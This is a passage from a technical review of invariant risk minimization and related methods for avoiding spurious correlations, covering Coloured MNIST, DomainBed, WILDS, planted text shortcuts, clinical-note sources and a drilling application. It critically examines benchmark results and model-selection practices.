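From these figures, the IRM model was right on about 72% of images whose colour agreed with the label and 66% of the others. It had therefore stopped relying on colour almost entirely, although it was still six points less accurate than the greyscale model in the test environment. (The calculation is approximate because it ignores memorised training images. For ERM, it gives an impossible 101% for images whose colour agrees.)

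Arjovsky and colleagues also tested whether the models met the definition of invariance. For each value of a model's output, they plotted the share of positive labels in each environment. An invariant model would give the same curve in every environment. The curves were closer together for IRM than for ERM, but IRM's curves still separated at extreme outputs. Few images have such outputs, so Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that there was too little data to estimate the small differences there and so remove them.

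### The ensemble game on four datasets

In 2020, Ahuja and colleagues repeated the Coloured MNIST test with the ensemble game and built three similar datasets. Two are Coloured Fashion-MNIST and Coloured dSprites, which uses simple shapes. In the third, the spurious feature is a small patch of noise whose position in a clothing picture depends on the label. The best possible accuracy without the spurious feature is 75% in each case. The table gives test accuracy over ten runs.

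| Method | Coloured MNIST | Coloured Fashion-MNIST | Coloured dSprites | Fashion-MNIST with noise patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.5 ± 0.7 | 22.5 ± 0.7 | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 20.1 ± 8.1 |
| Worst-case training | 15.2 ± 2.5 | 29.2 ± 8.6 | 10.3 ± 0.3 | 25.6 ± 9.1 |
| IRM | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 55.3 ± 12.4 | 51.8 ± 6.0 | 63.9 ± 11.0 |
| F-IRM | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 62.0 ± 2.0 |
| V-IRM | 49.1 ± 3.4 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 61.5 ± 0.5 |
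| ERM without the spurious feature | 71.4 ± 0.7 | 74.7 ± 0.5 | 67.0 ± 0.7 | 74.7 ± 0.5 |

Ahuja and colleagues concluded that the game matches or beats IRM's accuracy and varies much less between runs. The accuracy claim is only partly right, since V-IRM is almost 14 points behind IRM on Coloured MNIST. The claim about variation depends on how well they reproduced IRM. Their IRM accuracy on Coloured MNIST is four points lower than Arjovsky and colleagues reported, with a standard deviation almost four times as large. F-IRM is less accurate than the original IRM result of 66.9 ± 2.5 and varies at least as much between runs.

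The game's stopping rule probably also makes its results vary less between runs, because runs that stop at the same phase of the oscillation should resemble each other, whether or not the model is good at that point. On Coloured dSprites, V-IRM has the smallest spread of any invariance method in the table, but its accuracy of 50.0% is no better than guessing.

To help show what the models had learned, the next table uses training accuracy to estimate how often each model was right on Coloured MNIST when colour agreed with the label and when it did not.

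| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Right when colour agrees | Right when colour disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, 2019 result | 70.8 | 66.9 | 72 | 66 |
| IRM, 2020 result | 59.3 | 62.8 | 59 | 63 |
| F-IRM | 63.4 | 59.9 | 64 | 59 |
| V-IRM | 64.0 | 49.1 | 67 | 47 |

F-IRM relied only slightly on colour, but it was right only about 60% of the time in either case, while the greyscale model reached 71%. F-IRM's main weakness was therefore its poor use of shape. V-IRM still relied considerably on colour.

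The game's clearest success was V-IRM on Coloured Fashion-MNIST, with 69.0% accuracy in training and 70.2% in the test environment. The result for noise patches is less convincing than its test accuracy suggests, because all three invariance methods scored between 61% and 64% on test data but only 48% to 53% in training. They had therefore learned to predict against the patches instead of ignoring them.

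### Choosing hyperparameters without the test environment

IRMv1 needs a penalty weight λ and, in practice, a warm-up period before the full penalty applies. Arjovsky and colleagues chose these settings for Coloured MNIST using accuracy in all three environments, including the test one. This inflates the result, partly because a setting can score well by chance. If ten settings were equally good but their measured accuracies varied randomly with a standard deviation of five points, the highest-scoring one would on average look almost eight points better than it is.

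A more serious problem is that the test environment reveals colour to be unreliable. Someone with only the training environments would probably have chosen a different model. On new images from those environments, a model that predicts from colour alone is 85% accurate on average, while one that uses only shape is at most 75% accurate. Training on one environment and validating on the other doesn't help, because colour is still right 80% or 90% of the time in the held-out environment. Ordinary validation would therefore favour a very small λ, which makes IRM almost the same as ERM.

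The published accuracy of 66.9% shows that the IRMv1 penalty can find a model that mostly ignores colour, but not that a practitioner who didn't know which feature was spurious would have picked that model. The game's stopping rule has the same weakness, because it depends on knowing which feature is spurious.

### More test environments and smaller batches

A test environment in which colour is nearly always misleading also has the drawback of rewarding models for predicting against colour. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested IRM methods on Coloured MNIST in 19 environments, in which colour disagreed with the label on 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of images. They reported the average accuracy and the gap between the best and worst environments.

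This changed the ranking of the three methods they compared: IRMv1, the ensemble game and Fishr, which penalises differences between environments in the variance of the gradients. In the usual test environment, with 90% disagreement, the game came first and IRMv1 last. Below 40% disagreement, the order was reversed. Over the 19 environments, IRMv1 had the highest average accuracy, at 67.1%, and the game the lowest, at 65.5%. The game's average and gap in their main comparison imply that it was right on about 61% of images whose colour agreed with the label and 71% of the others. Its lead in the usual test environment therefore came from predicting against colour.

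A model's average alone would not show whether it relies on colour. The 19 environments are symmetrical around 50%, so the average is halfway between a and d. A model that predicts from colour alone averages 50%, and so does one that always predicts the opposite of what the colour indicates. The gap shows reliance on colour in either direction.

Almost all earlier work on Coloured MNIST had followed the original IRM code and computed each gradient on all 50,000 training images. Zhang and colleagues also questioned this practice and compared it with using batches of 1,024 images.

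| Method | Average accuracy, full batch | Gap, full batch | Average accuracy, small batch | Gap, small batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1 | 3.4 | 68.3 | 2.0 |
| IRMv0 | 65.4 | 4.7 | 68.4 | 1.3 |
| Ensemble game | 65.7 | 8.8 | 67.7 | 1.7 |
| Risk extrapolation | 67.4 | 3.8 | 68.4 | 1.7 |
| Bayesian IRM | 67.9 | 3.8 | 68.7 | 1.4 |
| Sparse IRM | 67.7 | 3.7 | 68.8 | 1.7 |
| Fishr | 67.5 | 4.4 | 68.7 | 2.1 |

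ERM averaged 49.2% with a gap of 90.7 points, while the greyscale model averaged 73.4% with a gap of 0.3 points. Small batches improved every method and reduced the game's gap by more than seven points. They also brought the seven methods within about one point of each other, so much of the apparent difference between the methods had come from how they were trained.

They attribute this to small batches making the gradients noisier, which helps training escape poor solutions. Sharpness-aware minimisation with full batches also made unlearning more durable, giving about 40% of the average gain. But Zhang and colleagues retuned the hyperparameters for small batches while keeping the original ones for full batches. Small-batch training also updated the weights thousands of times, whereas 500 full-batch passes update them only 500 times. Separating these effects would require a comparison with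 equal tuning and equal numbers of updates.

Two further experiments bear on whether the results would carry over to larger problems. Widening the network's hidden layer beyond the usual 390 units made nearly every method less accurate, which fits the earlier concern that large networks can satisfy the penalty by overfitting. Adding a third training environment made little difference. IRMv1 averaged 67.4% with two environments, where colour disagreement was 10% and 15%, and 67.1% with a third at 20%.

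The gains were also much smaller on CelebA, where hair colour was the spurious feature. ERM's gap was 10.7 points and IRMv1's was 10.2, compared with 86.4 and 4.2 on a dataset with artificially coloured objects. ERM evidently relied much less on hair colour than on the planted colour, so IRM had less to remove.

### Calibration as a measure of invariance

Models with the same accuracy can behave differently. In 2024, Yoshida and Naganuma compared IRM variants, including the ensemble game, by their calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches the share of its predictions that are right. If a well-calibrated model gives each image in a group a 70% probability of being positive, about 70% of them should be positive.

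Calibration is closely related to IRM's definition of invariance, which requires the average label for each feature value to be the same in every environment. If the model's output is the feature, and the same output corresponds to a 70% probability in one environment but 40% in another, the model isn't invariant. A model can also be miscalibrated by the same amount in every environment, so Yoshida and Naganuma measured both how good the calibration was and how consistent it was across environments. IRM with an information bottleneck was the most consistent, which they took as a sign that compressing the representation helps achieve invariance.

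Calibration cannot replace accuracy as a test, because a model that always outputs 50% is perfectly calibrated wherever half the labels are positive.

### Planted shortcuts in text

Most of the planted tests so far used images and a single way of creating the spurious correlation. In 2026, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* compared IRMv1 with ERM on text, using three kinds of shortcut:

- **Label-generated.** A word assigned to the label, such as "moon" or "sun", appears before every common function word, such as "the" or "of". It matches the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other, and never in the test environment.
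- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. The word misrepresents this variable in 1% and 10% of training texts, and in every test text.
- **Selection bias.** Nothing is inserted. The researchers select texts so that an existing property, such as length, fits the label in 70% and 90% of training cases and in no test case.

The three tasks were predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. For selection bias, the misleading property was the star rating of a review or the length of an article or description. A frozen DistilBERT model turned each text into 768 numbers, and training changed only a linear layer on top of them. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

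| Shortcut | Task | ERM, familiar data | IRM, familiar data | ERM, reversed shortcut | IRM, reversed shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Reviews | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Label-generated | News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Label-generated | Plots | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Confounding | Reviews | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Confounding | News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
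| Confounding | Plots | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection bias | Reviews | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection bias | News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection bias | Plots | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

In all nine cases, IRM scored higher than ERM when the shortcut was reversed, by 7 to 58 points, but 2 to 12 points lower on familiar data. This is good evidence that the penalty can work on text features from a pretrained model, and that it can work with more than one way of creating the correlation.

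The design was close to ideal for IRM because the shortcut was known, its strength differed between the two training environments, and a linear layer has little capacity to overfit. Fine-tuning the whole language model could give different results. The researchers also varied the difference between the training environments while keeping the shortcut's average strength the same. With no difference, IRM did no better than ERM. A small difference was often enough for IRM to help, and its accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

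The researchers chose λ = 100 by accuracy in the test environment, which was also a problem with Coloured MNIST. The exact value mattered little for label-generated shortcuts in reviews. With 20% of labels flipped, IRM's accuracy was between 63.5% and 67.8% for values of λ from 50 to 125, compared with 11.2% for ERM. For confounding, ERM scored higher than IRM in the search over λ, for every task, noise level and value tested. This conflicts with the main table and with the researchers' statement that all the IRM settings consistently did better. IRM's advantage under confounding is therefore less certain than its other two advantages.

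Label noise explains much of IRM's advantage on the news task. When the shortcut was generated from the labels and no labels were flipped, ERM reached 80.7% on the test data and IRM 73.3%. With a quarter of the labels flipped, ERM fell to 30.9% while IRM reached 80.5%. As in Coloured MNIST, flipping labels weakens the real signal until the shortcut is the better predictor. On the review task, IRM was ahead even without added noise (67.6% against 41.2%), probably because it is hard to tell from the text alone whether readers will find a review helpful.

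All three datasets had equal numbers of texts in each class, which matters especially for film plots, where the genre influences the words. Suppose a word appears in 60% of romance descriptions and 20% of thriller descriptions. If the two genres are equally common, 75% of descriptions containing the word are of romances. If only a fifth of the films are romances, the figure falls to 43%, even though the word is just as frequent within each genre as before. IRM would therefore treat even a sound feature as unstable if the mix of classes changed.

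### Gender and actors' names

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* also tested shortcuts that already carry meaning. One experiment used short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. Each task was to tell a mostly male profession from a mostly female one, such as physicians from nurses. Gender was typical of the profession in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. The researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to make gender a competitive shortcut.

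Over ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM. The gain was largest for pairs with similar biographies, where the text offers fewer other clues. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing. For disc jockeys and paralegals, the gain was 6.6 points with a standard deviation of 13.2. These tests used λ = 1,000, ten times the value in the main experiments, so a setting that works for one shortcut may not work for another.

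In the experiment with actors' names described earlier, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers planted a name in some of the training reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive ones and Adam Sandler in negative ones. They then tested performance on each review with no planted name, with the name that fitted its label, and with the other name.

| Test condition | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
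|---|---|---|
| No planted name | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name fits the label | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Name is misleading | 57.4 | 67.1 |

ERM has the higher average accuracy over the three conditions because its gains from helpful names make up for its losses from misleading ones. IRM's accuracy varies much less between conditions, but the names still affected it. A misleading name lowered its accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points and raised it on positive reviews by 5.1. These effects partly cancel, so the average loss of 4.9 points understates how sensitive the model was to the names on either kind of review.

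## Tests on naturally occurring shifts

People who train models for new hospitals, camera sites or text sources usually don't know which features are spurious, or whether their environments differ enough to expose them. Instead of IRM, they can use a simpler method, ERM with a good network and careful tuning.

### Seven image datasets under equal conditions

Published methods for domain generalisation had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing hyperparameters, so their scores were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to create IRM, tested it and eight other methods under identical conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020).

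The DomainBed test suite holds out one environment of a dataset, trains on the others and tests on the one held out, repeating this for every environment. Two of its seven datasets, Coloured MNIST and Rotated MNIST, are artificial. The environments in Rotated MNIST are digits turned by different angles. The environments in VLCS, PACS, Office-Home (everyday objects) and the much larger DomainNet are different collections or styles of image. Terra Incognita uses the wildlife photographs of Beery and colleagues, so the suite also tests for the kind of failure that motivated IRM.

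Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its hyperparameters. They compared three rules:

- **Training environments.** Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. This assumes that the test environment resembles them.
- **Leave one out.** Hold out each training environment in turn, choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out ones, and retrain on all of them.
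- **Oracle.** Choose by accuracy on data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark, but it shows what better selection could achieve.

Each method was tested with 20 random hyperparameter settings per test environment, and the whole study was repeated three times, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. The table gives average test accuracy in percent. The last row is the unweighted average of the five datasets not made from MNIST.

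| Dataset | ERM, training environments | IRM, training environments | ERM, leave one out | IRM, leave one out | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 66.6 | 67.3 | 66.7 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
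| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 47.9 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 35.7 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
| Average without MNIST | 63.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 | 63.2 |

Under every selection rule, IRM is on average one to two points behind ERM on the five non-MNIST datasets. Most of the gap comes from DomainNet, where IRM's results also vary much more between repetitions. Without DomainNet, the two methods are only 0.2 points apart when models are selected using the training environments. On Terra Incognita, IRM is slightly ahead under that rule and about two points behind under the other two.

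Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no method that beat ERM's average over all seven datasets by more than one point, whichever model-selection rule they used. Under the oracle rule, IRM's average is slightly above ERM's (69.2 against 68.9), but only because of Coloured MNIST.

The Coloured MNIST results also show how much the selection rule matters. The random search produced IRM models that mostly ignored colour, and oracle selection identified them. Selection by validation on the training environments picked different models, and IRM's advantage of nearly 12 points disappeared.

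IRM may have been at some disadvantage because its penalty weight and warm-up length had to be tuned within the same 20 trials. The exact scores are also hard to check. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's released code and seeds produce different hyperparameter settings from those used for the published results. Differences of less than a point therefore deserve little weight, and they don't favour IRM.

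On four of the datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM scored higher than any average they found in the earlier literature. On PACS it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. They suspect that the larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning were responsible. Augmentation trains the model on altered copies of each image, for example with shifted colours, which discourages it from relying on whatever the alteration changes. It can therefore remove a spurious feature without comparing environments, if the practitioner happens to choose the right alteration.

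### Shifts chosen for realism

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that some of their datasets were realistic, pointing out that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easier to label a few cartoons than to generalise from photographs. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) raised a similar objection to recoloured digits and mixed image styles, and worked with specialists in each field to assemble ten datasets with more realistic shifts.

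The environments in WILDS include 5 hospitals that supplied tissue slides, 323 wildlife cameras and 2,586 product reviewers. In some datasets, the test environments don't appear in training. In others they do, but in different proportions, and the score is the accuracy in the worst one. For instance, a model that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

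Koh and colleagues report that models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse under the shifts, and that existing methods for handling distribution shift did not close the gap. They deliberately chose shifts that cause a large drop in performance. Several other realistic shifts they examined did not, including road scenes in new places and restaurant and business reviews by new users. WILDS therefore doesn't measure how often a change of environment is harmful.

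Accuracy can also drop for reasons other than a spurious feature. A new camera may photograph animals at an angle or in a light absent from the training images. The features that the model should rely on then take unfamiliar values, and a method that only removes unstable features can't correct for this.

WILDS also shows how hard it is to have both enough environments for IRM and enough data in each. Under the linear theory of Rosenfeld and colleagues, five hospitals are enough only if there are at most four spurious features. Another dataset has 120,084 environments, each a group of molecules with the same core structure. But it has only 437,929 molecules, fewer than four per environment on average, so a penalty computed separately for each environment would be extremely noisy.

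### Text from mixed sources

A more recent comparison, in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), uses text from real sources but controls how strongly the source predicts the label. The work is mainly about clinical notes. Suppose notes from one hospital mention drug abuse more often because it selected high-risk patients for the dataset. A model can learn to treat the hospital's writing style as evidence of drug abuse. If the hospital later switches to ordinary screening, the model will overestimate how likely its patients are to abuse drugs.

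They created this situation by subsampling existing datasets. In training, about 20% of the texts from one source and 80% from the other were positive, and they reversed these proportions in the main test. Three datasets combine different sources, such as two medical institutions. The other three use an attribute of the text or patient in place of the source: the patient's sex, whether a passage is fiction, or whether a comment mentions Black people.

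Tan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small pretrained language model, with each method. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, in percent, as the mean and standard deviation over five seeds. For downsampling, they removed texts from the training set until source and label were unrelated, then used ERM.

| Task | Source or attribute | ERM | IRM | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
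| Drug abuse | institution | 83 ± 3 | 85 ± 2 | 87 ± 2 |
| Death in hospital | route of admission | 37 ± 6 | 40 ± 5 | 47 ± 5 |
| Hate speech | data source | 51 ± 5 | 51 ± 3 | 61 ± 5 |
| Death in hospital | sex | 28 ± 2 | 31 ± 4 | 51 ± 5 |
| Logical entailment | fiction or not | 36 ± 5 | 40 ± 4 | 63 ± 0 |
| Toxic comments | mentions Black people | 51 ± 5 | 54 ± 7 | 72 ± 2 |

IRM matched ERM on one of the six tasks and scored two to four points higher on the others, but these differences are about as large as the variation between seeds. Downsampling outperformed both methods on all six, scoring up to 23 points higher than IRM. With proportions of 20% and 80%, downsampling discards about 60% of the training texts, so its gain is not due to more data. Like IRM, it requires knowing which source each text came from.

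The small gains are weaker evidence against IRM than they seem, because the environments in this test were unsuitable. Tan and colleagues used the two sources as environments. IRM's constraint allows a representation to encode the environment, so a model can recognise the source, apply a different base rate to each, and reach a lower training risk than a model that ignores the source. The IRM objective therefore permits the shortcut that Tan and colleagues wanted to remove.

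The constraint can also rule out the features the researchers wanted to keep. The mix of labels differed sharply between environments here, and such a difference makes even a sound feature fail IRM's test for stability, as in the example of words in film plots.

Tan and colleagues derive a different condition for robustness, which is that the model's output should not depend on the source among texts with the same label. A detector of drug-related phrases would satisfy it if it were right equally often at both institutions on positive notes, and also on negative notes. When the label is more common in one source than the other, a predictor can satisfy both conditions only if it makes no mistakes. A better test of IRM would use environments where the strength of the link between source and label varied, as the planted tests did.

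The tuning probably also left IRM close to ERM. On four of the six tasks, the selected warm-up was longer than the training run, so the full penalty probably never took effect. For drug abuse, the warm-up was 3,211 steps and training lasted at most 500. On the other two tasks λ was only 1.9, whereas values of 50 to 1,000 had worked for planted words and gender in text. Tan and colleagues chose these settings on validation data with the same link between source and label as the training data. They selected for the worst group's accuracy, but this was apparently not enough to favour a strong penalty.

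### Vibration in drilling wells

IRM did better in an industrial application. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a damaging vibration called stick-slip, in which a drill bit repeatedly stops and then spins much faster than the machinery at the surface. Sensors near the bit can measure the vibration but are expensive, so the model had to estimate its severity from 60 seconds of surface measurements, such as torque and weight on the bit.

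Each well served as an environment, with six used for training and three from other oilfields used for testing. The shift was substantial because all six training wells turned horizontal at depth, while two of the test wells were vertical. The table gives the prediction error averaged over five training runs. The error measure allows for small timing differences between the predicted and true series. The adversarial method trains features that a second network cannot use to distinguish the wells.

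| Test well | Baseline | IRM | Adversarial method | Baseline after fine-tuning on the test well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.100 |

IRM reduced the error on every well, by 8% on average. Yahia and colleagues also report a detection rate of 60% for severe vibration, compared with 20% for the baseline. They describe IRM and the adversarial method as performing similarly. The improvements are useful, but the comparison doesn't show that the invariance penalty produced them.

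The baseline was a recurrent network with a single output unit. The IRM model had the same kind of recurrent network followed by several further layers, so it differed from the baseline in architecture as well as in its loss. Yahia and colleagues had also tuned the architecture using the adversarial method. Training the IRM model with its penalty set to zero would have separated the effect of the architecture from that of the penalty. Yahia and colleagues tried five penalty weights from 0.01 to 1,000 and chose 1, which is small next to the weights used in the planted tests, although weights are not directly comparable between tasks. They do not report how much the results varied between the five runs.

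The relation between surface measurements and vibration may not be the same in every well, because friction along a horizontal section can absorb the vibration before it reaches the surface. When that happens, no representation of the surface data can recover the signal. In one example, the bit was vibrating severely but the surface torque hardly changed, and the adversarial model predicted almost no vibration.

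Fine-tuning the baseline on the first 10% of data from a test well took about a minute and a half and gave a lower error than IRM on two wells and the same error on the third. Unlike IRM, fine-tuning requires labelled data from the new well, but anyone who can run the downhole sensor there for a short time would probably do better to fine-tune.

### Hair colour and gender in photographs

The largest gain for IRM on real photographs in these comparisons is reported in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026), which used IRM as one of several baselines. The paper's own method trains a second network to recognise a known spurious feature, and penalises the main classifier for relying on the same parts of the image as that network.

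One dataset was CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. The task was to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature was gender, because few of the men are blond. The two training environments had different proportions of men and women. The table gives accuracy in percent over three seeds. The worst group is the combination of hair colour and gender with the lowest accuracy.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst group |
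|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.6 ± 0.0 | 39.6 ± 2.6 |
| IRM | 91.2 ± 0.0 | 82.0 ± 1.8 |
| Four methods that match feature distributions | 90.2 to 92.2 | 80.6 to 82.4 |
| Worst-case training over groups | 91.9 ± 0.3 | 84.1 ± 0.6 |
| eX2L, cosine version | 91.2 ± 0.3 | 84.1 ± 1.6 |

IRM lowered average accuracy by about four points and raised worst-group accuracy by 42. But the four distribution-matching methods, which are designed for a different kind of invariance, raised worst-group accuracy by almost exactly as much. Most of the improvement may therefore come from something all these methods have in common, rather than from their different penalties.

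The cause of the gain is unclear. One known difference is that ERM sampled its training images at random, while IRM and the four matching methods drew equally from the two environments. By Medina and colleagues' description, blond men make up 1.1% of one environment and 0.7% of the other, so they are rare in any mix of the two, and the sampling should hardly matter. Running ERM with the same sampling code would test this.

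The gain also did not appear on all of the other datasets. On a difficult set of computer-generated dog pictures with changing backgrounds, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 35.2%, compared with 54.9% for ERM. On an easier version, IRM was two points ahead, but this difference was within the variation between seeds.

### Whether benchmarks can reward invariance

Defenders of IRM can reply that most benchmarks cannot show its benefit. Ignoring a spurious feature helps only if the feature becomes misleading at test time.

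IRM may be more accurate overall than ERM only when the spurious feature is quite misleading. In the test that planted actors' names in film reviews, ERM was 14 points more accurate than IRM when the name fitted the review's label and 10 points less accurate when it did not. These results imply that ERM has the higher overall accuracy whenever the name fits in more than about 40% of the reviews. If the names fitted half the time, and so carried no information, ERM would still lead by more than two points.

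DomainBed's results are broadly consistent with this defence. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Coloured MNIST is probably the only one of their datasets in which the environment affects the true relation between image and label. In the others, it mainly changes what the images look like. Coloured MNIST is also the only dataset on which IRM clearly beat ERM, and it did so only with oracle model selection.

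Tan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, on many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". A method that gives up accuracy on familiar data for stability will tend to score poorly on such a benchmark. The pattern is not universal. In their own tests, ERM's accuracy on familiar text was a poor predictor of its accuracy after the reversal, while the strength of the link between source and label in the test data predicted it well.

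The ranking of ERM and IRM also depends on the score used. On CelebA, with the same models and photographs, ERM is four points ahead of IRM in average accuracy but 42 points behind in worst-group accuracy, so someone who reports only the average would conclude that IRM had failed.

The defence explains why IRM does not do better on datasets like PACS, but it does not explain every disappointing result. Invariance can help on Coloured MNIST, yet IRM gained nothing there when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models without test data. Invariance can also help on the reversed text datasets, as the success of downsampling shows. IRM's gains there were small, probably because the environments were unsuitable and the penalty was weak. A practitioner could easily reproduce both problems.

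The defence also narrows the case for IRM. If spurious features usually remain helpful in the new environments that people care about, ERM is usually the better choice there. IRM would be worth its loss of accuracy in familiar environments mainly where people have reason to expect those features to reverse their relationship with the label, or where errors in a small group matter more than the average error.

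### Pretrained models

Larger networks and better pretraining could reduce the need for IRM by making stable features easier to learn. The DomainBed results partly support this, since a larger pretrained network was probably one reason ERM beat earlier methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that standard techniques for improving accuracy in familiar environments are also very effective at improving it in new ones.

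But pretraining does not remove a misleading correlation from the data used for fine-tuning. BERT had been pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and it still learned to rely on the source of a text when fine-tuned with ERM. The network that failed on blond men had also been pretrained, on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet.

Medina and colleagues also repeated the difficult dog-picture test with a more modern network, ConvNeXt-Base. ERM still had about 13 points lower accuracy in the worst group than worst-case training over groups. They did not include IRM in this test. None of these comparisons used a large language model, so they don't show whether the gap between ERM and IRM changes at that scale.

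### The ensemble game on natural data

DomainBed, the text comparison, the drilling study and the eX2L experiments all left out the ensemble game. The earlier tests by Zhang and colleagues included it on VLCS and PACS, where it scored one to two points below ERM, mostly in familiar environments. On the Pile, the language-model version of the game had 4% lower perplexity than ERM in new domains.

A fair comparison on DomainBed would first need a different rule for when to stop training, because the one Ahuja and colleagues used on coloured images depends on knowing which feature is spurious.
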